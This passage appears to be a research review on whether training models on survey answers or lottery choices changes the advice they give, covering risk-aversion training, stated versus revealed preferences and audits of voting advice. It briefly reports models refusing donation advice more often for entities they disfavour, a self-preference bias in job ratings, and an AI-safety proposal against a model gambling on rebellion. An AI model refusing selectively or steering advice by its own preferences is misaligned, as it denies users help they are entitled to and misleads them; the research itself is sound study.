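| Jo | Answer letters | About 1,050 questions | No, the public's full spread | No visible change |
| Dierking and colleagues, everyday values | Whole sentences chosen from two options | 219–254 questions per copy | Yes | Moved strongly to the trained side |
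| Terry | Names of sports teams | 98 or 99 answers | Yes, but not on politics | Often confused or contradictory |
| Rozado | Partisan text | A body of text for each side | Yes | Mostly matched the intended side |

The amount of training data explains little. Jo's model was trained on more than four times as many questions as any one copy in the everyday-values experiment, yet its prose did not visibly change.

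Model size could matter more. Jo's model is tiny by current standards, and a small model may lack the general concepts that would connect a survey answer with an essay. But training could still change how it wrote. In a second experiment, Jo trained the same model on short answers to about 870 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Although this was fewer questions than in the Pew training, the model cut about a third of its stories short and told jokes without punchlines. These changes were in length and style, not opinion, but they show that training on a few words of text can affect free writing when training on answer letters does not.

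The *Family Feud* result suggests a difference between training on letters and training on text that may also help explain the everyday-values result. Dierking and colleagues trained their models to reply with the full text of the chosen option, such as a sentence about leaving travel plans open, rather than with A or B. Making such a sentence more probable changes how the model handles words that it would also use to discuss someone's holiday. Making "A" more probable has no such direct connection, because the letter stands for a different view in every question. The connection is closer still for Rozado's models, which learned from partisan text, because political writing is full of arguments for policies and so resembles policy recommendations.

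I would expect the direction of the training to matter at least as much.

Jo's training targets did not favour either side. Matching the spread of opinion on the death penalty would not have to make the model's replies more favourable or more hostile to it, even if survey answers and prose drew on the same valuation. The absence of a visible change is therefore weak evidence about the effects of one-sided training. The type of loss also matters. When Dierking and colleagues used reward training and reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the models became about as one-sided as with unanimous data, picking the majority's side on 93% of new questions at the strongest setting. With a 55–45 split, the figure was 70%.

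The wording of the test questions may also explain some of the difference. The everyday-values experiment prompted the model for the perspective it "would normally take", which invites an opinion. Jo's questions had no such wording, so the neutrality norm could apply as usual.

On balance, the everyday-values results favour a shared valuation, because models trained on fixed options showed the same lean on new subjects and in free prose. Rozado's results are also consistent with a shared valuation, but those models may also have learned to imitate partisan writing. Terry's results could reflect either weakened neutrality or incoherence. The World Values Survey adapters seem mainly to have learned to answer in the required form.

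Jo's result looks like format learning, but a masked valuation could also explain why the survey answers changed while the reply on universal healthcare stayed as balanced as before. Asking the model for advice could distinguish the two explanations, provided that the training favored one side. The two Pew-trained copies would suit this test because they learned opposite answers to the same political questions. The test would only require asking each copy for a balanced essay and then asking it the voter's question about her two candidates.

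## Experiments that train models on choices under risk

Researchers can write an attitude to risk as a formula and use it to generate as many training answers as they like, without surveying anyone. Risk also matters to people who would never ask a chatbot about a carbon tax, such as someone with savings to invest or an operation to consider. The neutrality norm should interfere less, since questions about savings are seldom political.

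### From a utility function to a training label

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, u(x), which measures how much the person values receiving x dollars. To value a gamble, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person will accept a lower average payout to avoid risk. If each extra dollar adds more, the person will give up money for a chance at a big win.

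Take a choice between $150 for sure and an even chance of $100 or $210. The gamble pays $155 on average. With logarithmic utility, the two options score

sure sum: ln 150 = 5.0106

gamble: ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 210 = 4.9761

so the person takes the $150. A sure $145 would have been just as good as the gamble.

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions in which a number θ sets the degree of risk aversion:

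u(x) = (x^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or ln x when θ = 1

A person with a negative θ seeks risk. At θ = −5, utility is proportional to x⁶. With x in hundreds of dollars, the sure $150 scores 1.5⁶, or 11.4, and the gamble scores ½ × 1⁶ + ½ × 2.1⁶, or 43.4. This person takes the gamble and would choose it even over a sure $180.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used functions like these to write training data. Each prompt described two lotteries, A and B, and the answer the model had to learn was a single letter. They drew the letter at random, with the odds set by the difference in expected utility (U):

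P(riskier option) = σ(c × [U(riskier) − U(safer)])

Here σ is the logistic function, and c sets how reliably the better option is chosen. In the logarithmic example the difference is −0.0345, so with c at 100 the label would be the gamble about 3% of the time. The training data therefore contains occasional mistakes, as a person's answers would. The aim was to survey a client, work out the client's utility function, and train a model that takes risks as the client would.

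### Six attitudes and two training methods

Wang and colleagues tried six target functions on six open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Three functions came from the θ family. Two more had constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that adding the same sum to every outcome never changes the choice, and a number α sets how strong the aversion is. The sixth came from prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, which treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight. They set the reference point at $500, so every outcome in the example above counts as a loss, and the function favors the riskier option for its chance of a smaller loss.

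They compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the carbon-tax training, −log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the labelled letter y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected letter, r, and a frozen copy of the original model, whose probabilities are p₀:

loss = −log σ(b × [log(p(y)/p(r)) − log(p₀(y)/p₀(r))])

The DPO loss depends on how far the odds on the labelled letter have risen since training began, and the constant b sets how sharply the loss responds to that rise. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Under supervised fine-tuning, the loss starts at 1.61 if the label is B and 0.22 if it is A. Under DPO, it starts at 0.69 for either label, and with b at 1, doubling the odds on the labelled letter lowers it to 0.41.

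The table gives each function's valuation of the example gamble, followed by the percentage of new lotteries on which the trained models matched the target, averaged over the six models.

| Target function | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Choice | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 (logarithmic) | $145 | Sure $150 | 83.2 | 89.7 | 76.7 |
| θ = 0.71 | $148 | Sure $150 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 78.9 |
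| θ = −5 | $187 | Gamble | 87.7 | 96.6 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.1 | $154 | Gamble | 79.2 | 91.9 | 82.9 |
| α = 2 | $143 | Sure $150 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Prospect theory | $156 | Gamble | 82.5 | 88.6 | 74.7 |

DPO was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Its lowest accuracy was 84.6%, while supervised fine-tuning fell as low as 57.6%, not far above guessing. Because the labels contain errors, even someone who knew the target function would have matched only 94% to nearly 100% of them. Showing untrained models up to 40 sample choices in the prompt didn't improve their accuracy.

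These scores somewhat overstate how well the models learned attitudes to risk. Very different attitudes lead to the same choice whenever one lottery is plainly better. The α = 0.1 function values the example gamble within a dollar of its average payout, so for most pairs of lotteries with unequal averages, a model could match that function's choice by picking the higher average, without learning anything about risk.

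The four-option lotteries are a stricter test because the models had not trained on them. Average accuracy fell from 91% to 80%, but guessing would give only 25%, so the models had learned more than when to print A and when to print B. A bit under half of the drop comes from noisier answers, which lowered the best possible score from 97% to 92%.

### From lotteries to questionnaires

Wang and colleagues next replaced the lotteries with a questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT). It asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they are to do 30 risky things and how risky each one seems. The items cover money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, and include betting a day's income on a horse race and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Wang and colleagues gave the scale to Qwen2.5-7B and to three copies of it trained by DPO with θ at −5, 0.71 and 1.

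The risk-seeking copy gave the highest scores for financial risk-taking and the lowest for how risky things seemed. The copies differed much less in the other four domains. This fits poorly with the idea that training shifts one general valuation of risk, as the "cautious" direction in Gemma suggested. The copies seem instead to have learned an attitude to gambling with money, the subject of the lotteries. Models without this training may be more consistent across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by their appetite for risk in three different tasks, and five of them moved by at most one place. But the DOSPERT result comes from a single small model, so it is weak evidence.

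The other questionnaire was the Grable-Lytton scale, 13 multiple-choice questions that financial planners use to gauge a client's tolerance for risk. One question offers a choice of game-show prizes, from $1,000 in cash to a 5% chance of $100,000. Totals of 18 or less count as low tolerance and 33 or more as high. Training with θ at −5 raised all six models' scores, by 3.6 points on average, and moved each model from the "average" band to "above average". Training with θ at 1 lowered the scores by only 0.9 points.

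Instructions in the prompt had a far larger effect than training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without lottery training scored 15.9 when told to play a cautious person and 44.6 when told to play an aggressive one, a difference of 28.7. The copies of that model trained with θ at −5 and 1 differed by only 5.7. If a user's own words work like these instructions, lottery training would have little effect on the advice given to someone who says she can't afford to lose money, and more effect on the advice given to someone who doesn't mention risk.

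All of these tests measured what a trained model would choose, do or find risky itself, not what it would tell a user with savings to invest or an operation to consider. One of Wang and colleagues' cautious prompts told the model to imagine advising a very conservative client and to give the letter of the option it would recommend, but they used that prompt only on the untrained models. This is a pity, because they mention personal advice as one of the main uses of chatbots.

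### Matching a person's appetite for risk

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained models to take on the risk attitude of whoever the prompt describes. They had each model label 400 invented people as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Then they used DPO to make the model prefer a statement that fitted the person's label, such as one about the thrill of a risky bet, over a statement that didn't.

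For the test, the models played new characters and said which sure sums they would accept in place of a gamble. Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers, using a parameter λ for the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Training moved Llama's λ in the right direction, raising it from 0.32 to 0.55 for characters who avoid risk and lowering it from 0.42 to 0.16 for characters who seek it. But even the characters who avoid risk still gave losses less weight than equal gains, since their λ was below 1. The standard figure for people, which Wang and colleagues used in their own target, is 2.25.

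Like the SubPOP models, these learn to answer as someone else and may acquire no attitude of their own. But the labels could still affect advice. Llama had classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and those guesses became its training targets. A financial adviser built this way might steer a woman towards bonds before she had said anything about risk.

### Choosing with a user's money

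More recent work on risk training comes from AI safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should make models averse to risking their own resources, so that a model with bad goals would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on a rebellion. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) found that the resulting caution partly carries over to large ones. At astronomical stakes, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option 2% of the time before low-stakes training, compared with about 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 52% after DPO.

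Among the lottery-training studies, a follow-up by Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing advice. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* repeated the training on four newer models and included a test set in which the money belongs to a user. The target attitude to risk was α = 0.01 per dollar. This is close to the α = 2 function above, which is 0.008 per dollar because Wang and colleagues divided all sums by 250. The table shows how often each model chose the option that this attitude favours, before and after "tie-training", a form of supervised fine-tuning in which some questions have equally good options.

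| Model | Own money, before → after | User's money, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 89% | 21% → 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 59% | 23% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 52% | 45% → 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 16% | 32% → 27% |

In three of the four models, the trained attitude carried over to choices about someone else's money. The fourth model had not acquired the attitude in training. The stakes differ between the two sets, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the shifts in the Gemma models are far too large to be noise.

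Few users would want this attitude to risk applied to their savings. At α = 0.01, a 50% chance of winning a prize is worth at most about $69, however large the prize, so someone who consistently applied this attitude would take a sure $70 over a 50% chance of a million dollars.

Dhoot and colleagues also tried a method that seems to limit the spillover. They wrote a description of a character that is risk-averse with its own resources but follows users' preferences with theirs, then trained models to behave as if they had read it. The best version of Gemma-4-31B chose the cautious option 91% of the time with its own money and 26% of the time with a user's, which was close to its rate before training. The separation was weaker in Gemma-4-12B, where the best version chose the cautious option 57% of the time with a user's money.

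This task is still some way from giving advice, because the model picks from a menu with exact probabilities and returns only a label, without explanation. The menu may also matter a great deal. When the researchers removed it and asked what share of a budget to put into a gamble, the models trained on menus often fell back on their training template and committed the whole budget. A model that makes cautious choices from a menu could therefore be reckless in a conversation.

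A sixth of the open-ended prompts in the character training asked for advice, for instance on whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20% more. But nobody scored the replies for how much risk they recommended.

### A test with savings and an operation

No study appears to have trained a model on lottery choices and then measured the financial or medical advice it writes. Training on written risky advice, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), doesn't test whether training on choices affects advice, because the advice is already in the training data.

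*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave released models descriptions of 800 households and recorded the share of savings that each model recommended putting into stocks. Experiments that train models on choices under risk could use the same measure. Changing only the household's answer to a question about risk tolerance moved the recommended share by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so even a fairly small shift from training should be detectable across 800 households.

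The test would start with two opposed models, one trained on lottery letters with θ at −5 and the other on lottery letters with α at 2. Each would write an essay on the merits of shares and savings accounts, to check that neither openly takes a side. Both would then advise the same households, once with the household's answer about risk included and once without it. If the Grable-Lytton results carry over, the recommendations should shift most when the household has said nothing about risk.

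A medical version could ask about a choice between a knee operation that usually ends the pain but sometimes makes it worse and physiotherapy that reliably helps a little. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests a useful control, which is to measure a model on bare numerical gambles first, then add the real-world setting and see how much its choices change. By using the same odds in a lottery, a savings plan and an operation, a researcher could see which settings the trained attitude carries over to. The DOSPERT scores predict that it would carry over to the savings plan but mostly not to the operation.

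## Whether a model's stated preferences predict its advice

Released models already favour some things over others, even without training on survey answers, so researchers can study the link between opinion and advice without training a model themselves. They ask a model what it prefers (its stated preference) and then look at what it chooses in concrete situations (its revealed preference). The more closely the two match, the more plausible it is that a stance trained into a model through survey answers would show up in its advice.

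### Donation advice

The closest study is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers tested five frontier models on 72 entities that a user might donate to, but did not name the models or the type of entity.

To measure stated preferences, they showed a model two entities and asked which had "the most positive impact on the world". The 72 entities make 2,556 pairs, and they asked about every pair five times, alternating the order. They turned the answers into Elo scores, a rating that chess players use:

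Elo = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

Every entity starts at 1,500, so the expected number of wins in a round of 71 comparisons is 35.5. An entity that wins 50 of them scores 1,964. Ranking by Elo therefore gives the same order as ranking by number of wins.

In separate conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in the lottery, named two of the entities and asked, "Which one should I donate to?" Slama and colleagues again ran every pair five times. Another user wanted to split $100,000 among 36 of the entities. The table shows how each model's preference scores correlated with its other answers. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

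| Model | Its own direct ranking of 36 entities | Advice on pairs | Split of $100,000 | Refusing more often for less-preferred entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

These correlations are very high, but the advice question is nearly the preference question reworded. The user gives no reason to favour either entity and presumably wants the money to do good, so the obvious answer is whichever entity does more good. The advice on pairs matched the stated preferences on pairs more closely than the model's own direct ranking did. The two figures cover different numbers of entities, so they aren't strictly comparable, but switching from "positive impact" to "donate" seems to have changed the answers less than switching from pairs to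 a list. The $100,000 request also included an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities, which explicitly calls for the model's judgement of merit.

In the toy formula for advice, f (how much better one option fits the user) was zero in all of these requests, so the user's needs could not offset the model's own ranking. The voter who cares about schools and buses gives the model another basis for its advice. A comparable donation test would have the user say that she wants to help people in her own town, and then check whether the model still recommended its general favourites.

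Slama and colleagues also had to work around the neutrality norm, because the models often refused to choose on the grounds that donating is a subjective decision. The researchers added a sentence that accepted this and asked for a reasonable decision anyway. They also supplied the opening words of the reply, either by inserting them or by telling the model to begin with them, so that the model only had to fill in a name. They acknowledge that the added sentence may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. The correlations therefore describe what these models recommend when the prompt discourages them from refusing. Users who accept the first refusal get no recommendation, though persistent users might get one.

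When the researchers stopped supplying the opening words and repeated each request up to 100 times, all five models took more attempts to answer about entities they ranked low. If a model ranked both entities low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The reasons for refusing also differed. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96–99% for the most-preferred quarter. They appealed to neutrality in 27–30% of refusals about the least-preferred quarter and 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter.

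So a model can apply the neutrality norm selectively, and a user who asks about a disfavoured option may more often get the reply that the model can't take sides. But controversy could produce the same pattern. An entity that many people object to might rank low for its impact and also trigger more refusals, even if the low ranking doesn't cause the refusals.

### When the two questions are further apart

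Stated preferences predict advice much less well when the preference is a general principle and the advice concerns a particular case. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote items from personality questionnaires as principles for an adviser, for instance that someone who is upset with another person should try to see the other person's side. They then built 2,262 scenarios in which a user had to choose between an action that fitted a principle and one that went against it. They instructed 25 models to commit to one action, let them answer in their own words, and used a judge model to record which action each one recommended.

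The principles models endorsed were poor predictors of what they recommended. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. Some of this mismatch is reasonable, because a scenario brings in considerations that a general principle leaves out. Someone who believes in thinking before acting can still tell a friend to grab the last cheap ticket home. The donation requests, however, brought in no such considerations.

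In the same experiment, Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people choose between the actions in each scenario and sampled 20 replies from each model. Where people split evenly, a model's replies still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a finely balanced question, even a small trained stance could reverse its advice to almost everyone who asks.

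*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental health advice, falls between these results. It described 19 cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 free-text recommendations. For the same cases, 29 of the models also rated long lists of possible treatments on a seven-point scale. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when the question asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often suggested options they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. The question was yes-or-no, so they could have answered that no medication was suitable. How a user frames a request can therefore lead a model to recommend a treatment that its ratings would not predict.

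### Advice and effort

A preference could also affect how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the pairwise method that Mazeika and colleagues had used before their citizens' assembly training. They measured seven models' preferences among outcomes that included saving people of a given nationality or religion, saving animals, and adopting particular policies on matters such as tax and the environment. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won, and this outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

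Three judge models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preference made no detectable difference. The table compares this with other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
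| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The other results show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferences were too weak to affect the essays, but stronger preferences for one outcome over the other didn't produce larger gaps in quality. Letting the models reason before writing didn't produce larger gaps either.

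Slama and colleagues found a similar split between advice and effort within the same five models. They gave the models reading-comprehension questions and said that the user would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but by less than one percentage point, and a third showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, though those tests were too small to detect a modest one.

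A preference probably affects a model's choices and its effort in different ways. To answer a donation question, the model has to compare two entities, so whatever ranks them inside the model directly affects the answer. In the competition, the funded outcome is unrelated to the essay's subject, so a preference for that outcome can improve the essay only if the model treats it as worth working for. A model could therefore have a ranking that affects its choices without motivating it to work harder.

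The null result on effort therefore gives little reassurance to the car buyer, who is asking for a comparison. It is more relevant to a user who wants help with unrelated work and happens to mention a cause the model disfavours. Help with arguing for the disfavoured side is a different case, because the preference bears on the content. In the everyday-values experiment by Dierking and colleagues, the trained models were noticeably worse at writing from the viewpoint they had been trained against.

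### A preference that researchers could switch

All the evidence so far in this section is correlational. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) were able to change a preference and observe the effect. Some models don't reliably identify themselves when software connects to them directly, without the public chatbot's standing instructions. The researchers could therefore tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or that it was a rival.

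This one line strongly affected word associations. GPT-4o matched ChatGPT's name with good words and the rival's with bad ones on over 90% of items when told that it was ChatGPT, but on fewer than 1% when told that it was the rival.

Lehr and colleagues then tested whether the preference affected judgements that a user might act on. In one vignette, an executive asked about a candidate for a marketing job whose profile praised one AI model and dismissed another. The other vignettes concerned security software and a hospital chatbot, each built on one of the rival models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the candidate or product on seven-point scales. In 20 of 24 tests, the models rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher.

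| GPT-4o's assigned identity | Candidate who praised GPT | Candidate who praised Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Gemini | 5.05 | 5.12 |

The candidates differed in nothing else, so the assigned identity must have caused the reversal. But the gaps are tiny compared with the near-total preference in the word task, probably because a job application contains much that has nothing to do with AI. Lehr and colleagues summarise the ratings as favouring the option that matched the model's identity 65.6% of the time. They calculated that figure by comparing the spread of the two sets of ratings, so it doesn't mean that the models recommended the matching candidate in two cases out of three. No model wrote a recommendation or chose between candidates side by side. Even so, a fifth of a point could decide between two otherwise equal applicants.

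An instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered the overall figure only to 64.9%. A company that deploys a model with a trained stance might not be able to remove the stance's effect on advice with such an instruction.

### Assigned personalities

Changing what a model reports about itself doesn't always change what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tests of behaviour. In one test, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some would make it lose points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected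 by chance.

The researchers next told the models to adopt a personality. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether they gave in to the user's opinion. Models told to be self-disciplined reported more self-discipline but took about as many risks with the cards as before.

Human personality traits may be the wrong categories for language models, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used five traits derived from how models behave. Human raters scored 2,500 samples of the models' writing, and the models' self-reports still did not match their behaviour, except on wordiness.

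When a model's stated preferences do match its behaviour, the match can depend on testing both in one conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a detailed questionnaire predicted models' behaviour within a single session about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. Across separate sessions, the questionnaire no longer predicted sycophancy, but it still predicted implicit bias and honesty. A model that can see its earlier answers may just be staying consistent with them. The donation study avoided this problem by asking each question in a new conversation.

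An agreeable personality is also much vaguer than a ranking of 72 entities, and it doesn't determine what to say to a user who disagrees about a moral dilemma. So the personality results fit with those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, and they contradict the donation results less than they first appear to.

### How large the gap is

Several researchers have put a number on the gap between stated and revealed preferences, and the number depends heavily on what they count as a mismatch. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared answers to general questions with choices in specific scenarios. Their measure is

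deviation = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

where P is the probability that the model follows a given principle. It averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their examples shows why this may be too high. The GPT model agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and said that a self-driving car should swerve into one person to spare five. It then said that the car shouldn't swerve into two people, which they count as a deviation. But agreeing to sacrifice one person doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two.

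Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as equality or social power, in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.56 on F1, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 for a perfect match, although its stated attitude and chosen action conflicted in just 15% of cases. The score is low largely because the model rejected few of the values, and F1 is sensitive to errors on rare answers.

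The gap looks more serious in medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer the decision. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

"ill": (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

"healthy": p × cost of a missed illness

"defer": a fixed cost

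Suppose that the probability of illness, p, is 0.2, and that a false alarm and deferring each carry a loss of 1. A model that rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness, because the expected loss is 0.8, compared with 2 for diagnosing health. If it rates a missed illness as only three times as bad, it should diagnose health, with an expected loss of 0.6.

When Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their cost weights, the stated weights predicted only 24–60% of the models' actual decisions, depending on the model and on how they asked. Weights estimated from the decisions predicted 61–82%. This comparison favors the estimated weights, which were fitted to the same decisions, but that doesn't explain why the worst stated weights predicted fewer decisions than random guessing among the three options would. The models often overstated how much more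 heavily they weighed a missed illness than the other error. A patient who asked a model how it weighs the two errors could therefore get a misleading answer.

### What a neutral answer hides

Much of the disagreement over the size of the gap stems from whether a model may decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. Each model compared the values in the abstract and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers varied whether the model could answer "depends" or say that it had no preference.

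| Neutral answer allowed for stated preferences | Neutral answer allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | No | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

A model with no firm preference between truthfulness and privacy must still pick one if the question requires a choice, and such near-random picks make its ranking of values less reliable. Allowing "depends" as an answer to questions about stated preferences removes these picks, because the researchers ranked the values using only decisive answers. But when they also allowed it in the dilemmas, some models declined to choose almost every time, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking.

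The middle row most resembles the carbon-tax case. The model can stay neutral when someone asks for its opinion, but the car buyer needs an answer. In that setup, the views a model does express predict its choices fairly well. The bottom row could mislead a developer into thinking that a model's values don't affect its actions, because there the model mostly avoided acting.

A model that often gives neutral answers may still favor one side. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely moved a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. When the models took a side, they leaned much as they had when forced to choose. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed neutral on about 84% of general questions, even when told to answer yes or no, but took sides in concrete scenarios. This pattern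 would appear whether the model's neutral answers masked a general preference or it had no general view and decided each case on its details, so the results can't show which is true.

### What this means for a trained stance

Fine-tuning on survey answers teaches a model specific answers, so it should affect advice most when a user's request calls for the same comparison as the survey question. A town councillor who asks whether to back a local carbon charge is asking something close to the survey question. A voter's request for help choosing a candidate is further from it, because the candidates differ on many issues and she has said which ones she cares about. A car buyer's request is further still, because the survey didn't mention cars. If the advice to the councillor doesn't shift, we have little reason to expect the advice to the other two to shift, unless the model is withholding an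 opinion from the councillor to stay neutral.

A correlation of 0.98 between an ordinary model's stated preferences and its advice doesn't guarantee that changing the preferences through training will also change the advice. Both may come from the same text. If thousands of web pages praise a charity, a model can learn from them to rank it first and to recommend it. Survey training acts directly only on the stated preferences, so if the model learns only to answer differently in the survey format, its stated preferences and advice will no longer match.

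In one of the two experiments that intervened on a model, a new identity changed its ratings of job candidates. In the other, a new personality barely changed its behaviour. Both experiments used prompts, and fine-tuning may work differently. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence on training. It compares the brands that 102 models name with the brands they recommend. The two differed in 26 of 42 product categories. For running shoes, models named Nike but recommended Brooks.

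Parikh traced the brand recommendations through three openly documented training processes. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method for training on survey answers, mostly left the recommended brand unchanged. Direct preference optimisation shifted recommendations by 11 to 24 percentage points in all three processes, even though its training data mentioned almost no brands, so training can evidently change advice on subjects its data barely mentioned. The supervised examples taught models to answer questions in general and did not push them towards one side, so their weak effect is limited evidence that fine-tuning on survey answers would leave advice unchanged. One-sided supervised training on lotteries did change how models chose with a user's money.

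A stance may also carry over more to other behavior in more capable models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks that they then had to perform, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. In the middle format of Mahajan and colleagues, stated and revealed preferences also matched more closely in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 between capability and closeness of match across the 16 models that had capability scores. Most of the training experiments on survey answers used small models, so they could understate how widely the same training would affect a large model's behavior.

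## Audits of voting, policy and everyday advice from released models

Auditors ask released models such as ChatGPT or Gemini for advice and record the answers. They can't measure a recommendation shift, because they have no earlier copy of the model to compare with. The audits below can therefore show that a model's advice is slanted, and on which subjects, but not that training on survey answers caused the slant.

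A model's tilt toward a party may also be partly good advice, as when it recommends a pacifist party to pacifists. But if three parties are equally pacifist and the model always names the same one, the voters' views can't explain the choice, so the model has some lean of its own.

### One policy view and eleven parties

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested models' voting advice in the last week before Japan's election of 8 February 2026. They sent 36,300 prompts in Japanese to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search posts on X as well as the web. In each prompt, an invented voter gave their gender, region and type of area (urban or rural), and asked which of eleven parties to vote for. In 24 of every 25 prompts, the voter also stated an opinion on one issue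 and called that issue the most important.

On the issues that mattered most, adding one opinion moved a party's share of recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points. Little else had much effect. The models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party to women 0.5 to 7 points less often than to men. Living in a town rather than the country made hardly any difference, and letting Grok search X changed no party's share by more than 2 points.

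Most of this is adaptation to the user, which a voter would want. The models' lean appears in their choice among left-wing parties. When a voter gave no opinion, the models chose the Japanese Communist Party at most 7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points stating an opinion added to that share.

| Opinion the voter stated | GPT-5 Mini | Grok 4.1 Fast without X search | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
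|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +65.8 | +97.4 | +54.4 | +37.3 |
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | +84.7 | +97.7 | +33.8 | +88.3 |
| Build cooperative relations with China | +60.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +41.7 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | −7.3 | −1.6 | +5.1 | +5.8 |

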